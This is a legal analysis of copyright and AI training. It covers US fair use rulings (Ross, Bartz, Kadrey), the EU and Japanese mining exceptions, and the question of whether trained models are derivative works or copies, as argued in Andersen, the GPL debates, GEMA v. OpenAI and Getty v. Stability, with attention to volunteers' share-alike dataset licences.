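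Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If that criticism is right, many short factual annotations would be outside copyright protection too.

On the first fair use factor, Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and had never shown them to customers. The court accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use. But Westlaw's headnotes help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The court found this "minimally transformative, at best".

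Ross also relied on earlier cases that had excused copying by software companies. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the defendants in those cases had to copy protected code to reach the unprotected parts they needed to make programs work together. Ross, however, could have written its questions from the free opinions it already had, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

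The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The third factor had favoured Ross in the trial court, but the appeals court counted it against Ross. Ross pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them. The change in approach matters for other developers because Bibas had measured the copying by what reached the public, which for most training is very little, whereas the appeals court looked at what went into the training set.

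The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The court also considered the market for training data. At the June 2026 hearing, Ross had argued that no such market existed because nobody else used headnotes to train AI (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*). But the court found that this market was "rapidly developing" and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on headnotes (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that there was no market.

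The court found that Ross used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw and in order to replace it. The loss of possible licence fees strengthened a case that Thomson Reuters was already winning. Mills therefore reads the ruling too broadly in taking it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

Brinsa also points to a footnote about Westlaw's terms of use. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after being told that this would break the terms. One employee had asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer. The court said this conduct counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith matters in fair use. So a company that knowingly evades a data publisher's terms may weaken its fair use defence even if the terms do not bind it. The effect is likely to be small, however. Under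 *Campbell*, a company that merely asks for a licence and is refused has done nothing wrong.

The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative. It only returned passages from existing opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed to two more differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of its training data. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should still trouble those companies. The ruling weakens one of their arguments, that training is transformative simply because a model learns from works instead of displaying them. But a developer whose model writes emails,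 code and poetry can still argue that the model's purpose is very different from that of any one book in the training set.

### Two rulings on books

Two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that argument in June 2025, within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that using books to train the models was highly transformative and therefore fair use, and that Anthropic could scan the books it had bought. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent general-purpose library whether or not it trained on them.

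Alsup said the case would have been different if the authors had claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. He compared their complaint about market harm to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books. He also held that copyright law does not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training data.

*Kadrey v. Meta* concerned 13 authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train Llama. In 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that the model itself was a derivative work. He later ruled for the developer on fair use too, but with great reluctance. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence for a better one. His decision affected only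 those 13 people.

Chhabria thought market dilution was the stronger argument for the plaintiffs. A model trained on romance novels can produce endless romance novels, which can take sales from human authors without copying a sentence from their books. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt because no teacher enables one person to produce competing books on that scale. But the plaintiffs had barely raised dilution and had no useful evidence of it. Their other two theories failed because Llama could not be made to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books, and Chhabria thought it circular to count lost training fees as harm.

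The two judges and the Third Circuit reached opposite results on every factor:

| Factor | Ross (appeal, 2026) | Bartz (training copies, 2025) | Kadrey (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | Against | For | For |
| Market harm | Against | For | For, on the evidence given |

Most of this pattern follows from the facts. Novels are more creative than headnotes, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for any particular novel. The disagreement about licensing markets is more fundamental. Developers owe a fee only if training is not fair use, so counting the lost fee as harm assumes the answer to the question the court is deciding. To avoid this circularity, the federal appeals court in New York held in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) that only traditional, reasonable or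 likely markets count. The same court held in 2006 that an owner cannot block a transformative use just by offering licences for it. On that approach, how much the licensing market matters depends on the first factor, which would reconcile *Ross* with the California rulings. Ross's use was barely transformative, so Thomson Reuters could count the fees it had lost.

The California decisions do not bind other judges, and *Ross* binds only courts within the Third Circuit. No appeals court had ruled on training a generative model when the Third Circuit decided *Ross*. Mills described the main cases as still in progress in late October 2026.

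#### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete or retrain any model, and it received no licence for future training.

Anthropic paid the sum for the way it had acquired and stored the books, not for training on them, which Alsup had already ruled lawful. Somebody who publishes a dataset free of charge will find it hard to use the settlement as a precedent, because a company can usually download such files without using a pirate site. The volunteers might reply that they allowed downloads only on their terms, so a company that never meant to respect those terms had no permission to download. Alsup did not consider that situation. Chhabria would probably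 be unsympathetic, because he judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training.

How developers acquire training data is still becoming more important as grounds for suing them. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it scraped their websites in breach of their terms and bypassed technical protections. The claim about bypassing protections rests on a separate part of US law, so it may succeed even if training is fair use. Open datasets rarely have technical protections to bypass.

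### Market harm when the price is zero

Thomson Reuters sells subscriptions and authors sell books, but the volunteers give their files away, even to commercial users, so it is not obvious that they have a market that training could harm.

A developer would argue that share-alike licensors lose no sale when a company trains on their files, because the company would have paid nothing if it had complied. It would also call the share-alike term an attempt to control its business, since nobody trades in promises to share alike. It could add that compliance may be impossible. A model trained on two datasets with incompatible share-alike licences cannot be released under both, and nobody can sell an exemption for a dataset with hundreds of contributors. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted in its 2025 report that the fourth factor may favour fair use where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable.

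The volunteers have a reasonable answer, because the fourth factor covers a work's value as well as its market. A company that takes the files and gives nothing back deprives the volunteers of the non-cash benefits that the Federal Circuit recognised in *Jacobsen*. If other companies do the same, fewer people may visit the project or contribute to it, because they can get what they need from a model. This is a version of Chhabria's dilution argument that concerns contributors instead of book buyers.

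The volunteers can also cite *Philpot v. Independent Journal Review*, which the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states decided in 2024. Larry Philpot had posted a concert photograph online under a Creative Commons licence that let anyone use it if they credited him. A news website used it without credit. The court held that this was not fair use and counted market harm against the website, even though Philpot had offered the photograph for free. So the fact that a work is free is not in itself a defence for copying it. But the website had simply republished the picture, which was clearly not a transformative use, and it is much harder to say the same of training a general model.

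The result is likely to depend more on what the company builds than on what the volunteers charge. If it uses their annotations to train a tool that produces rival annotations for the same users, the case looks a lot like *Ross*. The free licence even helps the volunteers, because the company could have complied but found it easier to ignore the terms. If the company trains a general chatbot on their files and billions of others, the volunteers would have to show that the chatbot measurably reduced the value of their project. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not show that even for books, which have cover prices and sales records. Dataset publishers who also sell commercial licences, as Artifex and Entr'Ouvert did with software, would have better evidence.

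None of this gives much support to the ban on surveillance. The fourth factor covers uses that replace a work or take its licensing income. A police camera system may harm the people it watches and appal the volunteers, but it does not reduce demand for annotated files. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court similarly said that a parody may lawfully destroy the market for a song by ridiculing it, but not by replacing it.

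### Statutory permission in Europe and Japan

The European Union has no general fair use defence. Its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, a term it defines broadly. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot opt out of this exception, and contract terms that contradict it are unenforceable. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable.

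The directive predates ChatGPT by three years, and some copyright owners argue that its drafters never meant it to cover models that write competing text. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, a duty that would make little sense if Article 4 didn't apply to training.

The question went to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 in *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian news publisher had sued Google because its chatbot summarised an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot reproduces the works it learns from, whether Article 4 covers that copying, and whether the provider is responsible when the chatbot displays parts of an article. For data licences the second point matters most. If Article 4 covers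 training, an owner who has not opted out cannot attach conditions to it. If it doesn't, most commercial developers in Europe need a licence and have to accept its terms. (A Munich court's treatment of song lyrics that a model had memorised raises the separate issue of copies inside the weights.)

German courts have gone furthest in applying the exceptions to training data. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had published a dataset of links to nearly six billion captioned images. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check that the caption matched. The agency's terms forbade automated programs. In September 2024 the Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The exception applied even though companies could use the dataset for commercial models, because LAION had published it free of charge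 for researchers as well.

This leaves a considerable gap in any data licence. A nonprofit can build a dataset under an exception that overrides contract terms, and a company can then train on that dataset. The company still needs its own legal basis for the copies it makes, but the owner's conditions may no longer apply to the dataset.

Japan goes further than the EU. Under Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, anyone may use a work as far as necessary for data analysis or another purpose that does not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses. The exception covers commercial training and has no opt-out. It does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also considered that training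 a model to reproduce the expression in particular works has a purpose of enjoyment and falls outside the exception. The volunteers sell nothing, so they would struggle to show unreasonable prejudice, and announcing that they object to training would not by itself change the result.

### Can a licence condition count as an opt-out?

In the EU, an ordinary share-alike term almost certainly does not reserve the right to mine. Article 4 requires an express reservation, and a share-alike licence grants permission to copy without mentioning mining. Creative Commons says its licences should not be read as opt-outs. A developer can therefore mine CC BY-SA material under Article 4 without complying with the licence.

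A term that forbids AI training outright is express enough, but it must also be machine-readable, and the courts in the LAION case disagreed about what that requires. The regional court suggested, without having to decide, that the agency's ban in ordinary English might be enough because software can now understand such text. The Hamburg appeal court was stricter. In December 2025 it upheld LAION's victory and held that Article 4 also protected LAION, because the agency's terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. It allowed a further appeal. On its reasoning, the same ban might be a valid opt-out today because language models can now interpret website terms, but a cautious publisher would not rely on that.

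The safer method is a signal that crawlers already look for, such as an entry in robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website may collect. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey robots.txt. This method suits newspapers better than volunteers. A group that keeps its files on someone else's platform usually cannot edit that platform's robots.txt, and an open licence encourages others to post copies elsewhere, where there may be no signal.

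A ban on surveillance is harder to turn into an opt-out, because it restricts one use of a model rather than mining itself. The volunteers could reserve the right to mine their data and then grant permission to anyone who accepts the ban. Nothing in Article 4 appears to prevent this, and a commercial developer in the EU would then have to accept the ban to get permission. The ban would not bind research organisations using Article 3 and would have no effect under Japan's exception. In the United States, a judge would still ask whether the training was fair use.

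Combining an opt-out with the volunteers' share-alike term would achieve much less. That term applies only to someone who shares an adaptation, so a company that trains a model privately does nothing the licence forbids, whether or not a copyright exception applies. To achieve more, the volunteers would have to write a condition that applies to training itself, or persuade a court that the model is an adaptation of their files.

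## Andersen v. Stability AI: is a trained model a derivative work?

If a court accepted that a model is an adaptation of the volunteers' files, their share-alike term would bind anyone who distributed the model, including people who had never seen the volunteers' website. In the United States, the volunteers would have to show that the model is a derivative work.

The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, a film version, an abridgment or any other form that recasts, transforms or adapts the original. Judge Alex Kozinski of the federal appeals court for the western states thought this wording "hopelessly overbroad", since every book borrows from earlier ones. Kozinski (1998) explained in *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* that his court had therefore added two requirements. A derivative work must substantially incorporate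 protected material from the original, and it must exist in a "concrete or permanent form". The court interpreted these requirements in two disputes about video games.

### A cheat device and a disc of game levels

The Game Genie fitted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console, and replaced single bytes of data while a game was running to give players extra lives or let them float over obstacles. Nintendo argued that the altered displays were derivative works. Farris (1992) rejected this for the appeals court in *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* The Game Genie contained no part of a Nintendo game and could not produce a display without one, and its effects were temporary. Farris compared it to a kaleidoscope, which does not necessarily create an unlawful derivative work when someone points it at a painting.

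Micro Star, a software distributor, downloaded 300 levels that players had made for the shooting game Duke Nukem 3D and sold them on a CD. Each level was a MAP file, a set of instructions telling the game which image to put where. The images stayed in the original game's art library, so Micro Star argued that it had copied nothing protected. Judge Kozinski rejected this argument, comparing the files to sheet music, which contains no sound but describes a melody precisely enough to count as a concrete form of it. He reasoned that the relevant protected work was the game's story, with its hero and setting, and that the new levels were sequels, which only the game's owners could authorise. He found that FormGen, one of those owners, was likely to win and ordered a preliminary injunction.

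The game's owners had allowed players to make levels as long as they offered them "solely for free". The parties argued over whether this licence was binding, but Kozinski thought it made no difference, because a valid licence prohibited selling the levels and without one Micro Star had no written permission at all. The term against commercial use helped to stop a company that had only downloaded other people's adaptations, which is the result the volunteers would like. It could do so because the levels were derivative works.

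Weights have some of the features that counted against Micro Star. A developer stores them permanently and can run them without the training files, whereas the Game Genie was useless without a cartridge. It is harder to show that weights incorporate protected material. A MAP file described a single game level in full detail, while weights determine how likely each possible next word is for any prompt. The comparison with sheet music works well if a model has memorised a text and reproduces it from a short prompt, but without memorisation the weights contain no equivalent of the score. Kozinski added in a footnote that the MAP files would not have incorporated Duke Nukem's protected expression if another game could have used them to tell a different story, and people use a general model to tell almost any story.

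*Micro Star* is more useful to cartoonists than to programmers or annotators. A cartoonist could argue that a model that reliably draws a character in new adventures has incorporated that character, even if it cannot reproduce any published panel. Programmers and annotators rarely have characters to protect. Copyright covers how they wrote their code or notes, but not what the code does or the facts in the notes, so they would have to find something close to their own text in the model.

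### Two claims about Llama and Stable Diffusion

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2023) relied on a much broader theory. They said Llama was a derivative work because it could not function without the expressive information Meta had extracted from their books. Judge Chhabria called this "nonsensical" because there was no way to understand the model as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. He also dismissed the claim that every output was a derivative work, since the plaintiffs had not identified one that contained any part of their writing.

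The ruling is brief but right about the theory it addressed. A historian's book may depend entirely on earlier histories without copying a sentence from them. Chhabria allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint and did not rule out a claim that Llama had memorised particular passages.

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* claimed that a trained model was a derivative work. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and later Runway over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures listed in LAION's datasets. In their first complaint, they alleged that the model contained "compressed copies" of the training images. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed that part of the complaint and told the artists to explain what they meant.

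As support, the amended complaint cited academic papers in which researchers got Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of some training images. It also included pictures that the defendants' products generated from prompts containing the artists' names, and quoted Stability's chief executive, who had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them.

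The claim survived this time. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the theory depends on whether the artists' works are "contained, in some manner," in Stable Diffusion. If they are, storing them as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" would not defeat the claim at that stage, much as a film is still a film on videotape or disc.

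The decision is weak authority for the idea that models are derivative works. Orrick had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, and he left the evidence for the later summary judgment stage. He also said he did not need to address the model theory, because Runway had not challenged a separate claim about the copies used in training. The chief executive cannot have been literally right, because a two-gigabyte file has less than half a byte for each of the five billion images that the complaint attributed to the larger LAION dataset. Stable Diffusion may well contain some images in recoverable form, but the artists will have to show that theirs are among them.

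Orrick's ruling matters most to companies that use models they did not train, because the surviving claims included one against DeviantArt, which had built an existing model into its own product. At that point, the artists had only alleged that protected material remained in the model, although the law firm Cline Williams, in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says evidence had sufficiently demonstrated it.

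*Kadrey* and *Andersen* conflict less than their results suggest. Chhabria supported his ruling with Orrick's own 2023 order, which required a derivative work to resemble the original or contain its protected elements. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had claimed only that Llama depended on their books, while the *Andersen* plaintiffs claimed that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the American position similarly. Courts have generally rejected the argument that a model is a derivative work simply because of its training data, and none has yet decided whether a model contains a copy.

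*Andersen* will not resolve this question soon. In February 2026, Judge Orrick mostly granted Andersen's request for more time and moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

### How much must the weights contain?

The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with Orrick's approach. It uses the same test for copies and derivative works, which is whether the model has retained substantial protected expression. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* gives the Office's reasoning that other digital files also encode or compress their contents, and those contents can be copies even though nobody can perceive them without a machine.

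Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this. They predict that courts will ask the more practical question of how easily someone can get the work out of the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, explain that the mere possibility of getting it out cannot be enough, because any language model has some minute chance of producing any text. A model has memorised a work only if it produces near-exact copies often enough to rule out coincidence.

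Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, although he had no clients as of July 2026. The test he and Cooper predict would not clear every developer, since researchers have extracted long passages from some models. But it would apply to each work separately. The same model could contain a famous novel and none of the volunteers' files, because models are more likely to memorise texts that appear many times in the training data.

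### Does the GPL propagate to models?

Programmers began asking about copyleft and models when GitHub announced its coding assistant, Copilot, in 2021. In *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL’d software?*, DeVault (2021), who disclosed that he had founded a competitor, asked what would follow if GitHub had trained the model on GPL code. The Software Freedom Conservancy later noted GitHub's admission that the system had encountered a copy of the GPL more than 700,000 times during training. This is good evidence that the training data included copyleft code. It is much weaker evidence that the weights contain any of that code, and Copilot was most likely to memorise the text of the licence itself.

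Supporters of the theory that the GPL propagates to models start from the licence's definition of a work "based on" a program. They argue that if a model has memorised some GPL code, its weights are such a work, so anyone who distributes them must license the entire model under the GPL and supply its source code.

Supporters disagree less about that step than about what would count as a model's source code. The French consultancy inno3 compares weights to object code, the compiled program that a computer runs, and compares the training data and scripts to source code. On that view, a developer would have to release its training data too. But inno3 goes too far in saying that nobody can modify weights without the information used to produce them, because Perplexity and Nvidia modified Llama 3's weights without it.

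The theory's best example is a small model described in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The model has five million parameters, and it memorises the 1994 version of the Linux kernel and prints it out. A programmer, mjbommar, built it to make a point about OSI, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software and was drafting one for AI. The kernel is under the GPL, but mjbommar released the whole project under the MIT licence, which has no copyleft, and said the project complied fully with OSI's draft.

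Turning a program into weights that reliably print it does not seem like a good reason to free it from its licence. On Kozinski's reasoning, the weights record the program much as sheet music records a melody. The example shows that a model can be a derivative work of GPL code. However, mjbommar trained this model to memorise a single program, and a large model trained on millions of programs may contain very little of any of them.

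#### Objections to the theory

No court has held that a model must be licensed under the GPL because a developer trained it on GPL code. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) takes this from Japanese open-source specialist Shuji Sado's November 2025 survey of the theory.

Sado (2025), in *Total Reciprocity Public License (TRPL v1.0)*, objected to a proposed licence that declared model weights a derivative work. Sado's main legal objection was the familiar one that a licence cannot make weights a derivative work by declaring them one. Copyright law differs between countries, so the result may too. Sado (2024), in *Curious about derived works and AI*, explained that Japanese law judges training and generation separately, so the GPL's duties arise only when an output resembles GPL code.

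*Share Alike and ML*, a report on EU law from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, finds that the terms "adapted material" and "technical modification" in Creative Commons licences fit trained models badly. Share-alike applies only if there is adapted material, and under the licences, merely changing a work's format does not create any. A developer could argue that training produces something too remote from the files to be an adaptation. A licensor would have to show that the model is close enough to the files to be an adaptation, but that training did more than change their format.

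Sado also fears that pressing the theory would lead developers to drop GPL code from their training data or keep their models closed, without producing more free software. The concern is serious because a company can already avoid the GPL's duties by selling access to a model and publishing nothing. Users of a closed model would gain no freedom either, which weakens the reply that copyleft exists to protect users' freedom rather than to maximise the amount of shared code.

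#### What the free-software organisations say

Terms.Law describes OSI, the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy as cautious about turning the theory into precedent. None of them has adopted it. OSI's final definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, leaves open whether weights are free by their nature or need a licence or other legal instrument to make them so.

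The Free Software Foundation is still studying the question. Krzysztof Siewicz of its licensing team spoke at a programmers' conference in 2025 about whether code written by a language model is a derivative work of the training data, according to birdculture's short summary, *FSF Examines Licensing Implications of Large Language Models for Free Software*.

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) has been the most openly critical of GitHub, but it has not gone to court over Copilot. As Kuhn explained in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, it set up a committee of experts to study the issue and make recommendations. In July 2026 SFC said it highly doubted that GitHub or similar companies would ever willingly release a model under a copyleft licence, though it thought the GPL could accommodate one.

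These organisations have good reason to be careful. A defeat would give every developer a precedent to cite, and a sweeping victory might be worse, because free software has relied on copyright's limits from the beginning. The GNU project, which produced the GPL, set out to write a free replacement for Unix. Projects like that would be at risk if a work became derivative merely because its maker had learned from earlier code.

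The reminder program Remind makes more modest use of the theory. Its notice says that it is unsettled whether a model trained on the code is a derivative work, but that if it is, and fair use does not apply, people may distribute the model only under version 2 of the GPL. The open-source lawyer Richard Fontana, posting as rfontana (2026) in *Is it free software?*, thought this seemed fine and observed that an earlier version had made claims about the model's output instead. The notice is accurate because it adds nothing to the licence. It may still be useful, since a developer who has read it cannot easily claim ignorance of the issue.

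### When one corpus contains incompatible licences

Critics of the theory can object that it could subject a model to incompatible licences. If a single GPL file among millions makes the whole model a derivative work, every other copyleft file in the training data must have the same effect. The Linux kernel is under version 2 of the GPL only, and the command-line program Bash is under version 3 or later. Each licence requires the whole of a derivative work to be under its own terms, so a developer that trained on both programs could not lawfully publish the model under either licence.

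Incompatible licence conditions do not defeat the legal claim. The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one based on "one or more" earlier works. If a studio merges two novels into a film without permission, both novelists can sue, and it would be no defence that their demands were incompatible. Under both versions of the GPL, someone who cannot satisfy the licence and their other obligations at the same time may not distribute the work at all, so the duties conflict only if the developer publishes.

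The fact that the file is one among millions does not help the developer either. Judge Learned Hand held in 1936 that copiers cannot excuse themselves by showing how much of their work they did not copy. If a model contains a programmer's file, the relevant comparison is with that file, not with the rest of the model.

The weak point is the assumption that training on a file is enough to make the model a derivative work of it. Under *Micro Star*, the model must substantially incorporate the file's protected expression, which it probably doesn't do for most files in a large corpus. Contradictory duties would then arise only among works the model had memorised. That could still happen, because widely copied code is more likely to be memorised and more likely to come from well-known copyleft programs.

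A law based on dependence would not necessarily help contributors of single files either. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have generated it when trained on the rest of the corpus without that work. They prove that if highly unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of outputs that depend on no single work approaches 100 per cent as the corpus grows. If unusual works are more common, some dependence can persist however large the corpus becomes.

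This test is a proposal about outputs, and courts do not use it. But it shows that a contributor of ordinary material could expect little even from a law that counted reliance as infringement. Removing one of the volunteers' 10,000 files would hardly change what the model could produce. Removing all of them might, but the test applies to each work separately.

Incompatible licences most affect what a court could order. A court would be reluctant to make a developer publish a model under version 3 of the GPL if that would infringe the kernel developers' rights under version 2. Publication is the remedy that copyleft supporters most want, and a mixed corpus makes it the hardest one to obtain. A court could still award money or forbid distribution, since both groups' licences would allow a ban.

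## GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI: is a trained model a copy?

A claimant who cannot show that a model is an adaptation can still argue that it contains a copy. If the weights contain a copy of one of the volunteers' files, anyone who copies or distributes those weights needs a licence or an exception. In November 2025, two European courts ruling a week apart reached opposite conclusions on whether particular weights contained copies.

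### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. It sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that this infringed sections 15, 16 (reproduction) and 19a (making a work available online) of the German Copyright Act.

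The main evidence was ChatGPT's output. In its claim, GEMA said that simple questions were enough to get large parts of the lyrics word for word (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the models gave the tokens (words and parts of words) of the memorised text probabilities "often close to 100%".

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled almost entirely for GEMA. DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026) explains that the court considered the lyrics embedded in the weights because a machine could make them perceptible indirectly. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were. Showing that a simple prompt could bring them up was enough to prove that the model contained the lyrics themselves and not just information about them.

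OpenAI relied on section 44b, Germany's version of the EU exception for commercial text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception covers copying to assemble training data, but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). Mining means extracting information from works, and these models had kept the works themselves. A month later, the Hamburg appeal court took a compatible approach in the LAION case, expressly limiting its ruling on this exception to steps before training. If higher courts agree with Munich, a developer in the EU can build a dataset without a licence but needs one for whatever its model memorises.

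CMS reports that the court also rejected two other defences. It held that songwriters had not impliedly consented, because nobody would expect a model to memorise and reproduce their work, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs even though users had typed the prompts.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and not to store them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Read literally, the storage ban would prevent OpenAI from running an unchanged GPT-4 on a server in Germany. The court also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. It saw no need to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

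GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", which Suno had allegedly stored and used in a way that made the results hard to tell from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The court forbade Suno to reproduce the songs or train on them without consent and ordered it to disclose its profits from them, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). That judgment was not final either, and the OpenAI appeal was still pending.

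### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, the image generator at issue in *Andersen*. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs.

That left a claim for secondary infringement, which UK law allows against people who import or deal in infringing copies. According to IRIS Merlin, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported or dealt in Stable Diffusion, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that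 the weights met this test, whether or not they contained any photographs, because making them had involved copying its photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an article can be intangible, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion's weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy". She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. The copying Stability had done during training was irrelevant.

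Getty won part of its trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion had put imitations of Getty's watermarks on some images. This is a small sign of memorisation, and it is unsurprising because a watermark appears on a huge number of training images, while most photographs appear only a few times.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty was due to argue the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks the Court of Appeal could reach the same result for different reasons, especially if it consults records of the parliamentary debates on the 1988 Act.

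### Evidence or law?

Most of the difference between the two results comes from the evidence. GEMA built its case on nine texts that ChatGPT could recite. Getty relied on a theory that did not require any photograph to be in the weights, so it had little reason to prove that one was. The judge found on the evidence that none was (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If GEMA had sued over songs that ChatGPT could not recite, the Munich court's reasoning would have given it no claim over the model's contents. Slaughter and May read the London ruling as having practical effect only for models that were trained abroad and do not store copies of the claimant's works, so a claimant who can show that a model stores such copies may still have a case.

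The statutes differ less than the results suggest. EU law covers indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form", and under the UK's 1988 Act, copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means. Getty's case was harder mainly because it no longer had its simpler claims. It had to fit the model into a provision about imported articles, while GEMA could sue directly for reproduction.

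The courts seem to disagree about what counts as storage. Mills & Reeve explain that, on the London court's view, Stable Diffusion may produce images nearly identical to its training images even though it does not store the works. The Munich court would have inferred storage from such outputs. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) describe that inference as uncontroversial in machine learning, provided the passage is long and distinctive enough. If the prompt did not supply the text, it must have come from the weights.

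The Munich court has the better argument on this point. The weights hold only patterns for most of the images a model was trained on, but a pattern specific enough to regenerate a particular photograph serves the same purpose as an image file.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) questions whether technical findings should carry so much legal weight. It notes that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on expert testimony, although the relationship between memorisation and legal copying remains unclear.

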